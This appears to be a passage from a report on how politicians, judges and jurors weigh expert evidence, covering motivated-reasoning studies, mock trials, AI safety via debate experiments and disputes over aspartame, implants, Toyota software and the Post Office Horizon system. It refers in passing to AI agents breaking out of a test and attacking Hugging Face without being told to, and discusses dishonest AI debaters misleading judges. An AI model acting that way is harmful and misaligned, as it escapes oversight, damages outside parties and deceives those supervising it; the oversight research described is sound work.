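*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether politicians' attitudes to private and public provision affect how they interpret evidence. In survey experiments, 954 Danish politicians saw figures on two suppliers of a public service and were asked which had performed better. Only one answer was correct.

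People can misread such figures even when the answer is clear. Suppose that 180 of 200 families are satisfied with one school and 240 of 300 with another. The second school has more satisfied families, but the first has a higher satisfaction rate, 90 percent to 80 percent. Someone who wants the second school to win can stop after comparing the totals, while someone who wants the first to win has a reason to work out the percentages. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

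Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports that the politicians' attitudes affected how they read the figures, with the same pattern for schools, rehabilitation after surgery and road maintenance. Politicians across the political spectrum were biased, and those with more extreme views were more strongly biased. Ordinary voters showed much the same bias.

The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome the bias. In a third experiment, they varied how much information the politicians received while keeping the suppliers' relative performance the same. Politicians who received more information relied more on their attitudes. This is probably because a longer list of figures gives readers more chances to find one that suits them, though the experiment did not establish the reason.

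Quartz's *Researchers have shown that politicians don’t let facts get in the way* notes a limitation: the researchers told everyone that the figures were fictitious. Politicians may take less care over invented numbers than over ones that affect a real school. They may also have answered based on their beliefs about real schools. Their answers would then be wrong, but we could infer less from them about how politicians treat real evidence.

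The comparison with AI is also inexact, because the politicians could work out the answer from their figures, whereas a senator who asks why agents broke out of a test cannot compute it. But if attitudes can distort arithmetic, they could easily distort a judgment about whom to believe. The Danish result also gives officials a reason to doubt that a developer's release of thousands more documents will by itself bring them closer to agreement.

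### Asking politicians to justify themselves

Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan tested whether having to justify a judgment makes Danish politicians and voters more careful. Politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their political attitudes and less on the information in front of them. In *Biased by Design?*, a summary of their research, they conclude that politicians resist attempts to reduce their bias more than voters do, and are more likely to double down on their beliefs.

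Christensen and Moynihan describe how people can reach the conclusion they want by playing down information that does not support it. Politicians may do this more readily when asked for reasons because defending a position in public is part of their work. Requiring written reasons could therefore lead to mistaken conclusions that are better argued.

Christensen and Moynihan's finding is a reason to hold politicians accountable by having them state in advance which result would change their conclusion, rather than by asking for reasons afterward, though the study did not test the advance requirement. A politician who must explain a conclusion already reached has an incentive to defend it, and the defense is harder to construct if the politician has already said what would change the conclusion.

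### When no side is at stake

Officials respond better to research when their politics have not already decided their opinion of it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued studies with larger samples more, which suggests they can use a simple indicator of quality. They did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, although a program that works in a rich country may not work in Brazil.

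In the second experiment, the researchers invited mayors to a session at a national convention, where a presentation explained that letters reminding taxpayers to pay are cheap and effective. Everyone also received a printed summary. Informing mayors raised the chance that their municipality adopted the letters by 10 percentage points. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33 percent increase among officials who attended, measured 15 to 24 months later. The two figures imply that about 30 percent would have used such letters without the session.

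A single meeting led to a real change in policy, but the letters were simple and inexpensive, and no rival expert argued that they would fail. Mayors who come to hear about research may also be more open to it than those who stay away.

Adam Zelizer found a similar openness in a state legislature in the American South. Working for a legislative caucus, Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. Zelizer could then compare support for each bill between the roughly 19 legislators who had received its briefing and the 56 or so who had not. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview with Zelizer, the work is presented as an optimistic account of lawmakers. These legislators too heard from only one source, which worked for colleagues they had reason to trust.

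Officials who accept research may still misjudge how much it shows. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023), a study conducted with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, compared policymakers with researchers and with practitioners, such as the staff of international organizations. Before seeing any results, policymakers were more optimistic than the other groups about how well development programs would work, and more certain of their predictions, though they said they were less familiar with the programs. After seeing study results, participants changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad. They also paid little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise an estimate is.

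Suppose an official expects a program to raise school attendance by 2 points and is fairly sure that the true figure lies between −2 and 6. A study then finds a rise of 8 points. If its confidence interval runs from 6 to 10, Bayes' rule moves the official's best estimate to 6.8. If the interval runs from 0 to 16, the estimate should move only to 3.2. An official who looks only at the figure of 8 will respond to both studies the same way. Vivalt's *Variance neglect* is named after this error.

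Variance neglect would lead officials to misjudge reruns of AI failures. A company could truthfully report "no breakouts" after testing ten independent agents or a thousand, but the true breakout rate could still be as high as 26 percent in the first case and is very unlikely to exceed 0.3 percent in the second. An official who likes the company's product, and gives extra weight to good news as Vivalt and Coville's participants did, would be even more likely to accept the weaker result.

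### Stories and expert information about AI

In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff describe a preregistered experiment about AI. With a leading AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story about AI, some contained expert information, and others gave only the think tank's background. One story described competition between the United States and China, and another told of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

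The researchers then recorded which legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar. According to an account republished by The Living Library, a story raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the background email, and expert information raised it about as much. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that legislators responded to ethical arguments as much as to economic ones, regardless of party.

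A click shows that an email caught someone's attention, possibly an aide's, but not that anyone believed it. No office received contradictory claims from two experts, so the experiment cannot show how legislators would choose between them. The result applies to an earlier stage, when an office decides which claims to look into. At that stage, expert information had no advantage over a story, even on a technical subject.

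A true story is also evidence, so this is less alarming than it may sound. Robert Williams's arrest proves that facial recognition can lead police to the wrong man, but it doesn't show how often that happens, which matters more to a legislator choosing between a ban and an accuracy standard. The Hugging Face break-in likewise proves that an AI agent can attack an outside company without being told to, but one incident is poor evidence of how often agents will.

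The absence of a party difference may not last. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025), which used a survey as part of its study of early AI policymaking in American states, found that AI policy appeared bipartisan at first and later became polarized. If each party adopts its own account of why AI systems fail, the pattern Kahan and his colleagues found for climate scientists could extend to AI experts. The Senate hearing on the Hugging Face incident does not suggest this had fully happened by September 2026, since Josh Hawley, a Republican, was among those who wanted developers to pay for the damage.

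### Which of Goldman's cues people use

People consider how many experts hold each view, and they do so fairly well when given the numbers. Koehler's participants put well-reviewed films about 35 points above the others, and quotes from the extreme reviews shifted their judgments by only a few points. Their general sense of how much the experts agreed was less accurate. Without a count, people have to estimate the consensus from the experts they have noticed, and their values affect whom they notice.

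Credentials have less influence. The Kahan experiment suggests that many people stop regarding someone as an expert when that person reaches a conclusion they dislike. This is the worst misuse of a cue in the experiments, because it prevents people from learning from an expert that a cherished belief is wrong.

Experts' interests are the cue people overuse. Those interests were a sensible guide for the Germans who knew that one scientist worked in industry, but a poor one for people who inferred a motive from general distrust.

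None of these experiments gave participants an expert's track record, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. They also did not test how well people judge long arguments between experts, which is the subject of research on mock juries and debates.

The direct comparisons give no reason to think politicians judge evidence better than the public. The Danish politicians were about as biased as voters, and asking them for justifications made them more biased. The Brazilian mayors and Southern legislators did respond to research, but each group had a single source and little reason to resist it. Those studies had no comparison group of citizens, so they cannot show that officials learn better than other people.

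Unlike most voters, a committee can poll experts, require them to disclose who pays them, or order a larger test. The experiments suggest doing this early, before members know which answer their party will want.

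## Experiments on adversarial argument before non-expert judges

In the experiments described so far, people mostly read an expert's conclusions. They did not watch experts attack each other's cases, as courts and committees hope will happen when they call both sides. Psychologists have used mock trials to test whether such attacks help judges and jurors recognize bad science, with mostly discouraging results. AI researchers have had pairs of experts argue over questions with known answers, and people who could not see the evidence themselves have often picked the right side. Legislative hearings resemble the mock trials more than these debates.

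### Whether judges and jurors notice a flawed study

American courts rely on adversarial argument to expose bad science. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable expert evidence out of trials. Judges could ask whether any observation could prove a theory wrong and how often a technique produces errors. The justices expected cross-examination and opposing witnesses to counter any bad evidence that was still admitted.

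Few judges seem able to apply these tests. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges and found that about 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability and 4 percent clearly understood error rates.

The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews three decades of experiments on the subject in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one, judges read about testimony that a social psychologist planned to give in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read that the psychologist's study was sound, and others that it had a flaw, such as having no control group (people who did not get the treatment). The flaws did not affect whether judges would admit the testimony.

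Lawyers who read the same material did no better. Of those surveyed, 95 percent would have asked the judge to exclude the testimony, and the quality of the study did not affect their answer. A judge therefore could not use their objections to identify the bad studies.

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, gave 248 jury-eligible people a case in which an expert described a study. The study was either sound or had one of three flaws: no control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced the study. Kovera lists this among the experiments in which jurors failed to recognize such flaws. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) was slightly more encouraging, as its 223 participants rated the sound study above the one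 with no control group, but not above the other flawed versions.

Jurors may therefore notice a missing comparison more easily than a misleading one. Suppose a company tests its AI agents with a new safeguard on easy tasks and without it on hard ones. Fewer agents break out with the safeguard, but perhaps only because the tasks were easier. A legislator who sees a difference between the two groups could easily miss this.

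### When an opposing expert helps

An opposing expert might show jurors flaws they cannot find themselves. Levett and Kovera tested this in 2008 with a written trial transcript, varying the quality of the defense expert's science and whether the prosecution called its own expert to respond. Jurors returned more guilty verdicts when the prosecution called an expert, but the increase did not depend on whether the defense expert's work was sound or whether the prosecution's expert discussed the defense expert's methods. The contradiction made jurors doubt all the experts.

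This means that anyone with a weak case, such as a company whose critics are right, could benefit simply by hiring someone to contradict the other side. Kovera's explanation is that an opposing expert made jurors question whether scientists in general accepted the research. Koehler's participants similarly thought economists were more divided after reading one comment from each side.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, jurors judged the evidence more accurately when an opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show them a study's flaws and explain why these undermined its conclusions. A scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors recognize a missing control group, but not an unreliable test.

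In another experiment, 155 mock jurors heard invalid testimony about hair found at a crime scene. They returned more not-guilty verdicts when a defense expert explained the testimony's limits, but instructions from the judge had no effect. Because the testimony was invalid, jurors who had lost trust in experts in general would have reached the same verdicts as jurors who recognized its flaws.

In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) avoided that ambiguity by giving every jury one strong expert and one weak one. They had 192 students, in 32 juries of six, hear a worker's claim that industrial chemicals caused his colon cancer. One expert's study of rats had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other's had none of these. Lawyers attacked both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same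 side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker study.

Before discussing the case, jurors in both conditions found the two experts about equally credible. After discussion, those who had heard about the flaws rated the stronger expert 1.55 points above the weaker on a six-point scale, compared with 0.40 points for the others. Their trust in the stronger expert rose, so they had not just become suspicious of both experts. Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the better study supported.

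The experts in these mock trials did not argue with each other directly, and none of the trials tested concurrent evidence, the practice in some courts of hearing rival experts together. *The Effectiveness of Expert Evidence* (Livesey, 2017) includes this practice among the solutions to problems with expert witnesses in Australia. The experiments closest to it come from AI research, where the experts answer each other in turn.

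### The proposal for AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems are trained to win arguments for different answers to a question, and a person judges which has won. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, a system will do best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie.

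A judge could follow such a debate without understanding the whole case. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how a debate eventually narrows to a claim that is easy to check. Suppose an expert's argument has a million steps, one of them false. If the opponent can say which half contains the error, and keep halving that part in the same way, they will reach a single step in 20 rounds, and the judge has to check only that step.

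Narrowing the dispute works only if the opponent can find the error. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate tricky physics problems. Dishonest debaters could make long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, but neither could locate the error. A judge would have trouble telling such an argument from a long honest one.

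### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues tested debate on hard questions about science fiction stories. The judge had not read the story and saw two possible answers, one of them correct. Two debaters who had read the story each defended a different answer. Most of the debaters were students on New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote short passages, and the software highlighted genuine quotations.

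After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and then either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who ends up 80 percent sure of the correct answer scores −0.32 before penalties, and one who is 90 percent sure scores −0.15. That gain outweighs the penalty for three more rounds, but not for four. The formula therefore encouraged judges to continue only while they were learning something, and to report their beliefs honestly.

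For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who had read the story but argued for an answer chosen at random, so the adviser was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after talking to the adviser. The debates were also shorter and revealed an average of only 3.5 percent of the story. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time.

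Judges still made avoidable mistakes. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could properly answer the other. In 46 percent of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had not used important evidence. When the AI model GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage. Judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with one adviser. GPT-4 was bad at quoting useful evidence and at defending wrong answers.

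Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection and got better arguments from AI models by having the model write 16 versions of each argument and another model pick the most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds and were limited to 900 words. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only the verified ones.

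| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Debate cut the human judges' error rate to 12 percent, from 22 percent with a single adviser. These judges were better than average, because Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations.

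In tests with AI models as judges, Khan and colleagues also made the AI experts more persuasive. The judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because skill helped the side with the correct answer more, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. An official is therefore more likely to be misled by one skilled advocate whom nobody answers than by two who oppose each other.

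Letting human judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate, but their confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues excluded judgments made with less than 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the questions remained, and the judges answered 94 percent of those correctly.

### Contested factual claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject about which many people have strong feelings. It used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles. The researchers recruited 34 people who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 skeptics. AI debaters argued that a claim was true or false and cited sources.

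Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, and skeptics and mainstream believers each gained about seven points. With a single AI adviser that was wrong about half the time, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The adviser did the most harm when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. In those cases, 51 percent of judges switched to the wrong answer. In debates, 12 to 20 percent of judges who had started out right switched to the wrong answer, depending on their initial confidence.

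In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 507 participants on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser produced no improvement.

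In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges were 57.6 percent accurate, which is not much better than tossing a coin. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from and could use only 100 words a turn. Accuracy rose to 65.3 percent when groups combined their members' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. It did not change when people discussed the debate with one another instead.

### Where debate failed

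The earliest experiments with these stories found no benefit from debate. Michael and colleagues describe tests by Alicia Parrish and others in which debates lasted only one or two turns, so debaters faced at most one rebuttal. Judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds, and the arguments may have added little to what they learned that way.

Debate also seems to need experts who know the answer. Carro and colleagues summarize research in which debate did not reliably beat answering directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, and another study in which it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at picking the right answer. So a debate between two engineers is unlikely to show a senator why an AI agent misbehaved if neither engineer knows.

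*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four tests of supervision. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, but success in all four tests fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

Rhetoric can also change a verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an attempt to anchor judges to a first impression. These techniques shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. This result may overstate the danger, since Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least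 one AI judge.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63 percent of the time when right and 59 percent when wrong, so these judges were learning little about who was guilty. With only four stories, some of the first speaker's advantage could be due to the suspects rather than the order. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, against 46 percent for the rest, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

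Using an AI model as the judge does not reliably solve the problem. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Why the debates worked better than the mock trials

The judges in the story debates only lacked information, but the mock jurors lacked the concepts needed to evaluate the evidence. Anyone who can read can see whether a quoted passage supports an answer, so an opponent can expose a misused quotation in one sentence. A juror may hear every fact about a study and still not understand why it needs a control group, so an opponent who wants to expose a confound has to teach the juror the relevant concept. This would explain why critics in the mock trials helped most when they explained a particular flaw step by step.

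Verified quotations also limited how much a dishonest debater could invent. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could make up another version of the story that made the wrong answer correct. Liu's judges did not know the detective stories and had no verified quotations to rely on.

The debaters were also evenly matched. Both had read the whole story, and in the AI debates both were copies of the same model. Their only stake was a place on a leaderboard, and the researchers knew which answer was correct. Salerno and colleagues also equalized their experts' pay and credentials, so a lack of outside interests cannot by itself explain why the debates did better. But both kinds of experiment may overstate how well adversarial argument works in real disputes, where one side may have more money, better lawyers and a reason to hide documents.

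### Which conditions a legislative hearing meets

| Condition in the most successful debates | Whether a hearing meets it |
|---|---|
| One of two answers is correct | Seldom, since several causes may have contributed to a failure |
| The judge can see which quotations are genuine | Only if the committee has the documents and its staff check them |
| Both sides have read all the evidence | Seldom after an AI failure, because the developer holds most of it |
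| The two sides are equally skilled | Only if the committee chooses its witnesses with this in mind |
| Nobody has an interest outside the debate | Almost never |
| Each side can answer the other | Yes, if the committee invites both and allows time for replies |
| The judge tries only to be accurate | Not reliably, since legislators also answer to voters and parties |

The Senate hearing on the Hugging Face break-in met few of these conditions. Sam Altman was absent, so senators could not put the witnesses' criticisms to the head of the company that held the records. The witnesses mostly recommended different remedies instead of giving opposite answers to the same question.

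A committee could come closer to the conditions of these experiments by choosing a narrow question of fact, such as whether the people who handled OpenAI's July 5 alarm had seen the June 27 warning about a message board. OpenAI and a critic would get the same staff messages in advance and would have to support each claim with a quotation. Aides would mark which quotations were genuine. The two sides could take turns speaking first, and before discussing the case, members could write down their conclusions and how confident they were in them.

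The same format would do much less to establish whether training caused the agents' behavior. That dispute depends on how to design a fair comparison, which is the kind of question mock jurors handled badly. The experts may not know the answer either until someone runs the tests.

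## What court-like procedures have done with technical disputes

Researchers who stage debates know the right answer in advance and can tell immediately whether a judge was fooled, but courts and agencies have to wait for later evidence, sometimes for decades. Enough time has passed to check how they handled disputes over a sweetener, breast implants, car software and a post office accounting system. The most ambitious plan for settling such disputes, the "science court," was proposed before any of these arose, but hardly anyone tried it.

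### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran a research laboratory in Massachusetts, put the idea to Congress and then published it in 1967. He thought that scientists who advised the government on questions that were part fact and part policy let their policy preferences color what they presented as fact. His solution was to give the facts a hearing of their own. In 1976 a task force advising President Gerald Ford worked out a procedure:

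1. The organizers pick a pending government decision that depends on disputed facts.
2. Each side gets a "case manager," a scientist who argues for it.
3. The judges are scientists from neighboring fields who have no stake in the outcome.
4. Each case manager lists factual claims, and the other accepts or challenges every one.
5. The case managers cross-examine each other, before the judges, on the claims still in dispute.
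6. The judges publish a report on what is known and what is not. They recommend nothing.

In a hearing on the Hugging Face break-in, such judges could consider the claim that separate services would have kept the agents from cooperating, but not the claim that OpenAI should have stopped the test in June, because that also depends on how much risk a company may impose on others.

Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so cleanly. The choice of question can favor one side. Somebody also has to decide how much evidence is enough to establish a claim, and people who would be harmed will reasonably ask for less proof of danger than people who would bear the cost of prevention. Critics also worried that judges who know a subject well would usually have a view on it already, and that those without one might be close to novices. Others feared that the reports would carry more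 authority than any panel deserves. Supporters replied that a finding would stand only until new evidence arrived, and that ordinary advice already mixes facts and values where nobody can see it.

The science court came closest to a real test in 1977, when Minnesota Governor Rudy Perpich proposed one on a high-voltage power line that farmers feared would harm their health. The farmers also wanted to debate whether the line was needed, and the plan collapsed. In *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public*, Kantrowitz (1993) was still recounting his efforts to get a major public test of the science court, 26 years after he proposed it.

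Participation in a science court was voluntary, which probably contributed as much to its failure as any of the objections did. A side that is winning politically gains nothing from a hearing, and one whose real complaint is about fairness, as the Minnesota farmers' partly was, would be unable to make its best arguments there.

### The board of inquiry on aspartame

In 1980 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held something close to a science court on the sweetener aspartame. The agency had approved aspartame in 1974 but suspended the approval after a neuroscientist and a consumer lawyer objected and doubts arose about research by the manufacturer, G.D. Searle. According to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration*, an audit for Congress, Searle had submitted nearly 170 studies.

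The FDA had to find out whether the studies had been done honestly before anyone could argue about what they meant. It commissioned detailed checks of 15 of them. According to GAO, university pathologists reviewed 12 and found few, if any, discrepancies that would significantly affect the results. The FDA concluded that the problems in the other three did not change the conclusions.

Three university scientists sat as a public board of inquiry and decided that aspartame did not cause brain damage. But they found that Searle's rat studies had not ruled out a risk of brain tumors, and they advised against approval until there was more research.

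The decision belonged to the FDA's commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, a pharmacologist who had held the post for less than three months when he approved aspartame in July 1981. According to UPI (1987), three of the six members of the team that advised him were unpersuaded. One of them, the statistician Satya Dubey, had called the tumor data "worrisome."

In the published decision, FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), Hayes accepted the board's findings on brain damage but rejected its conclusion on tumors. The disagreement was partly about how often untreated rats of the same strain develop brain tumors. Invented numbers show why this rate matters. Suppose 10 of 320 rats fed a sweetener develop tumors. If 1 percent of untreated rats get them, a result at least that high would occur by chance about once in 500 or 600 trials. If 3 percent do, it would occur about half the time. Hayes also relied on a Japanese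 study, finished after the main American ones, that found no increase in tumors.

Later evidence has mostly supported Hayes. A 2006 study of about 470,000 older Americans found no link between aspartame and brain tumors. In 2013 the European Union's food safety regulator judged aspartame safe at permitted levels, after a public consultation that, according to Food Safety Magazine, included more than 200 comments and a hearing for interested parties. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency listed aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, based on limited evidence about liver cancer, but a separate expert committee left the recommended daily limit unchanged.

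The board did not necessarily misread the rat data. The law required reasonable certainty of safety, and the three scientists thought Searle had not yet provided it, while Hayes thought it had. They disagreed about a factual question, the background rate, and about a non-factual one, how much doubt is tolerable. An official who hears that a commissioner "overruled the scientists" should ask whether he disagreed with them about the facts, about how much doubt to accept, or both.

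The reversal also damaged trust in the decision, because a regulator who reverses an independent panel will attract suspicion even when the regulator is right. Hayes added to the suspicion when he left the FDA in 1983 and became a consultant to a public relations firm that had worked for Searle. GAO looked for evidence that anyone had pressed him to approve aspartame and found none.

### Judge Pointer's science panel

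In the early 1990s, American juries heard many claims that silicone breast implants had given women autoimmune diseases, in which the body attacks its own tissues. The Los Angeles Times article *Wars of ‘Expert Witnesses’ May Be Headed for a Truce* reported that lay judges and jurors struggled with the science and often reached very different conclusions. Samuel Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, was handling the early stages of thousands of these lawsuits together.

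In 1996 Judge Pointer appointed four scientists, one each from toxicology, immunology, epidemiology and rheumatology, under a rule of evidence that lets judges choose their own experts. *Neutral Science Panels*, a study by the federal courts' research agency, the Federal Judicial Center, includes a questionnaire for screening such experts for conflicts and bias, and advice on how to instruct them and set their budget.

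Pointer asked the four only about general causation, meaning whether implants can cause such diseases at all. If the answer was yes, individual trials would decide whether implants had made a particular woman ill. The panel received material from both sides and heard their experts, but reviewed the research itself.

After two years, the panel reported that the evidence had "so far failed to show" that implants cause disease, according to California Healthline's *Silicone Implants*. Its members would give videotaped testimony that federal courts nationwide could use, so that each jury would not have to start over with a new pair of hired experts.

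A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reached the same conclusion in 1999. Some large studies have since reported more autoimmune disease among women with implants, but the FDA has questioned how data were collected in the best known of them. Regulators have also linked some implants, mostly those with textured surfaces, to a rare cancer of the immune system, which Pointer had not asked the panel about. The panel's answer has held up reasonably well on the question he asked, but an official who took it to mean that implants are safe would have been wrong.

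The panel had weaknesses. After it reported, the women's lawyers objected that one member had received money for other work from a company involved in the litigation, but Pointer let the report stand. The panel was also slow, taking two years. Dow Corning, a manufacturer that had gone bankrupt in 1995, agreed to a settlement of about $3.2 billion a few months before the scientists finished.

Robert Jones, a federal judge in Oregon, needed less time. He appointed technical advisers to help him decide whether the women's experts could testify, and ruled against most of that testimony in December 1996. His advisers only had to judge whether the experts' methods were sound enough for a jury to hear their testimony, which is less work than reviewing a whole field.

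### Toyota: two readings of the same software

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars after reports of unintended acceleration. The company blamed floor mats that trapped the accelerator pedal and pedals that stuck. Critics suspected the electronic throttle, in which a computer controls the engine's air supply based on the pedal's position.

The US road safety agency asked NASA to investigate unintended acceleration in Toyota cars because NASA's engineers knew how to search software for rare faults. According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (February 2011), the engineers did not find a fault that explained the reported accelerations, but they warned that this did not prove such a fault was impossible. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, left out the warning when he announced that "the verdict is in" and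 that there was no electronic cause.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, complained that the road safety agency had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to work out how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. The consultancy had an interest in saying so, but the complaint was easy to check because the government had blacked out large parts of the published reports.

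Lawyers for injured drivers then hired Michael Barr, a specialist in the software inside machines. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) explains that he led seven engineers who studied Toyota's source code (the program as its programmers wrote it) from January 2012. He and Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case over a 2007 crash that injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger.

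In Barr's account, the engine computer runs many small programs, called tasks, at once. One of them, identified as Task X in the court record, worked out how far to open the throttle. If an error in memory stopped Task X, the throttle could stay where it was after the driver released the pedal. Task X also ran some of the checks that should have caught such a failure. Barr concluded that the loss of Task X had more likely than not caused the crash.

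According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), Koopman testified that the academic standard for global variables is zero and that Toyota had more than 10,000, a comparison jurors could understand without training. A global variable is a stored value that any part of a program can change, so a mistake in one place can cause trouble anywhere.

Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. In October 2013 the jury found the company liable and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jurors could consider punitive damages.

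The difference in access accounts for part of the disagreement between NASA and Barr:

| | NASA's engineers | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked them | The road safety agency | Lawyers suing Toyota |
| Where they read the code | On Toyota's premises, on workstations in a controlled area | In a secure room, under court order |
| Time | About 10 months for the whole investigation | About 21 months from the start to the verdict |
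| The separate monitoring chip | Did not analyze its software | Criticized Toyota for not checking its code |
| Conclusion | Found no fault that explained the accelerations | A fault probably caused this crash |

NASA did see the code, despite rumors that it never had. Ellims (2013), in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, answered one such claim on an engineers' mailing list by quoting NASA's description of how it read the program. But Koopman (2014) stressed NASA's tight timetable and limited information, and pointed out that the monitoring chip, which was supposed to catch the main processor's mistakes, contained software NASA had not analyzed.

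Barr's conclusion contradicts LaHood's version of NASA's conclusion, but not the conclusion itself. NASA's team found no fault in 10 months and said that one might exist, which can be right even if another team finds one later.

Nobody has settled whether Barr was right about the crash. The court kept the code secret, so other engineers could not repeat his analysis. A task that dies in this way leaves no trace, and Barr showed only that software could have held the throttle open, not that it did. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation, but the prosecutors accused it of misleading customers about pedals and floor mats and did not allege a fault in its electronics. The evidence that the software was badly made is much stronger than the evidence that it caused this crash, and an official cannot tell from a verdict for the plaintiffs which of the two persuaded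 the jury.

### The Post Office convictions

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local branches of Britain's Post Office. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the difference and often prosecuted.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Many pleaded guilty because they could not explain the shortfalls and feared prison.

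Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, fought the charge. At her trial in 2010, her computer expert told the jury how Horizon might have gone wrong, and a Fujitsu engineer vouched for the system for the prosecution. Misra's side had asked for the records of Horizon's faults but received very little, so her expert could describe possible errors but not list actual ones. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

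Her trial had much of what people recommend for technical disputes, including two experts, cross-examination and an independent jury. It went wrong because only one side could see the evidence about the system. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction along with 38 others and held that the Post Office's failures to disclose evidence had made the prosecutions an affront to the court's conscience.

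### How a judge chose between Coyne and Worden

More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. The judge, Peter Fraser, was a lawyer without technical training, though he often heard technology and construction cases. He tried the contract issues first, then held a separate trial on the computer system. Fraser noted in his judgment, held by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), that the parties had needed time for disclosure and expert evidence. He allowed each side one computer expert, Jason Coyne for the subpostmasters and Robert Worden for the Post Office.

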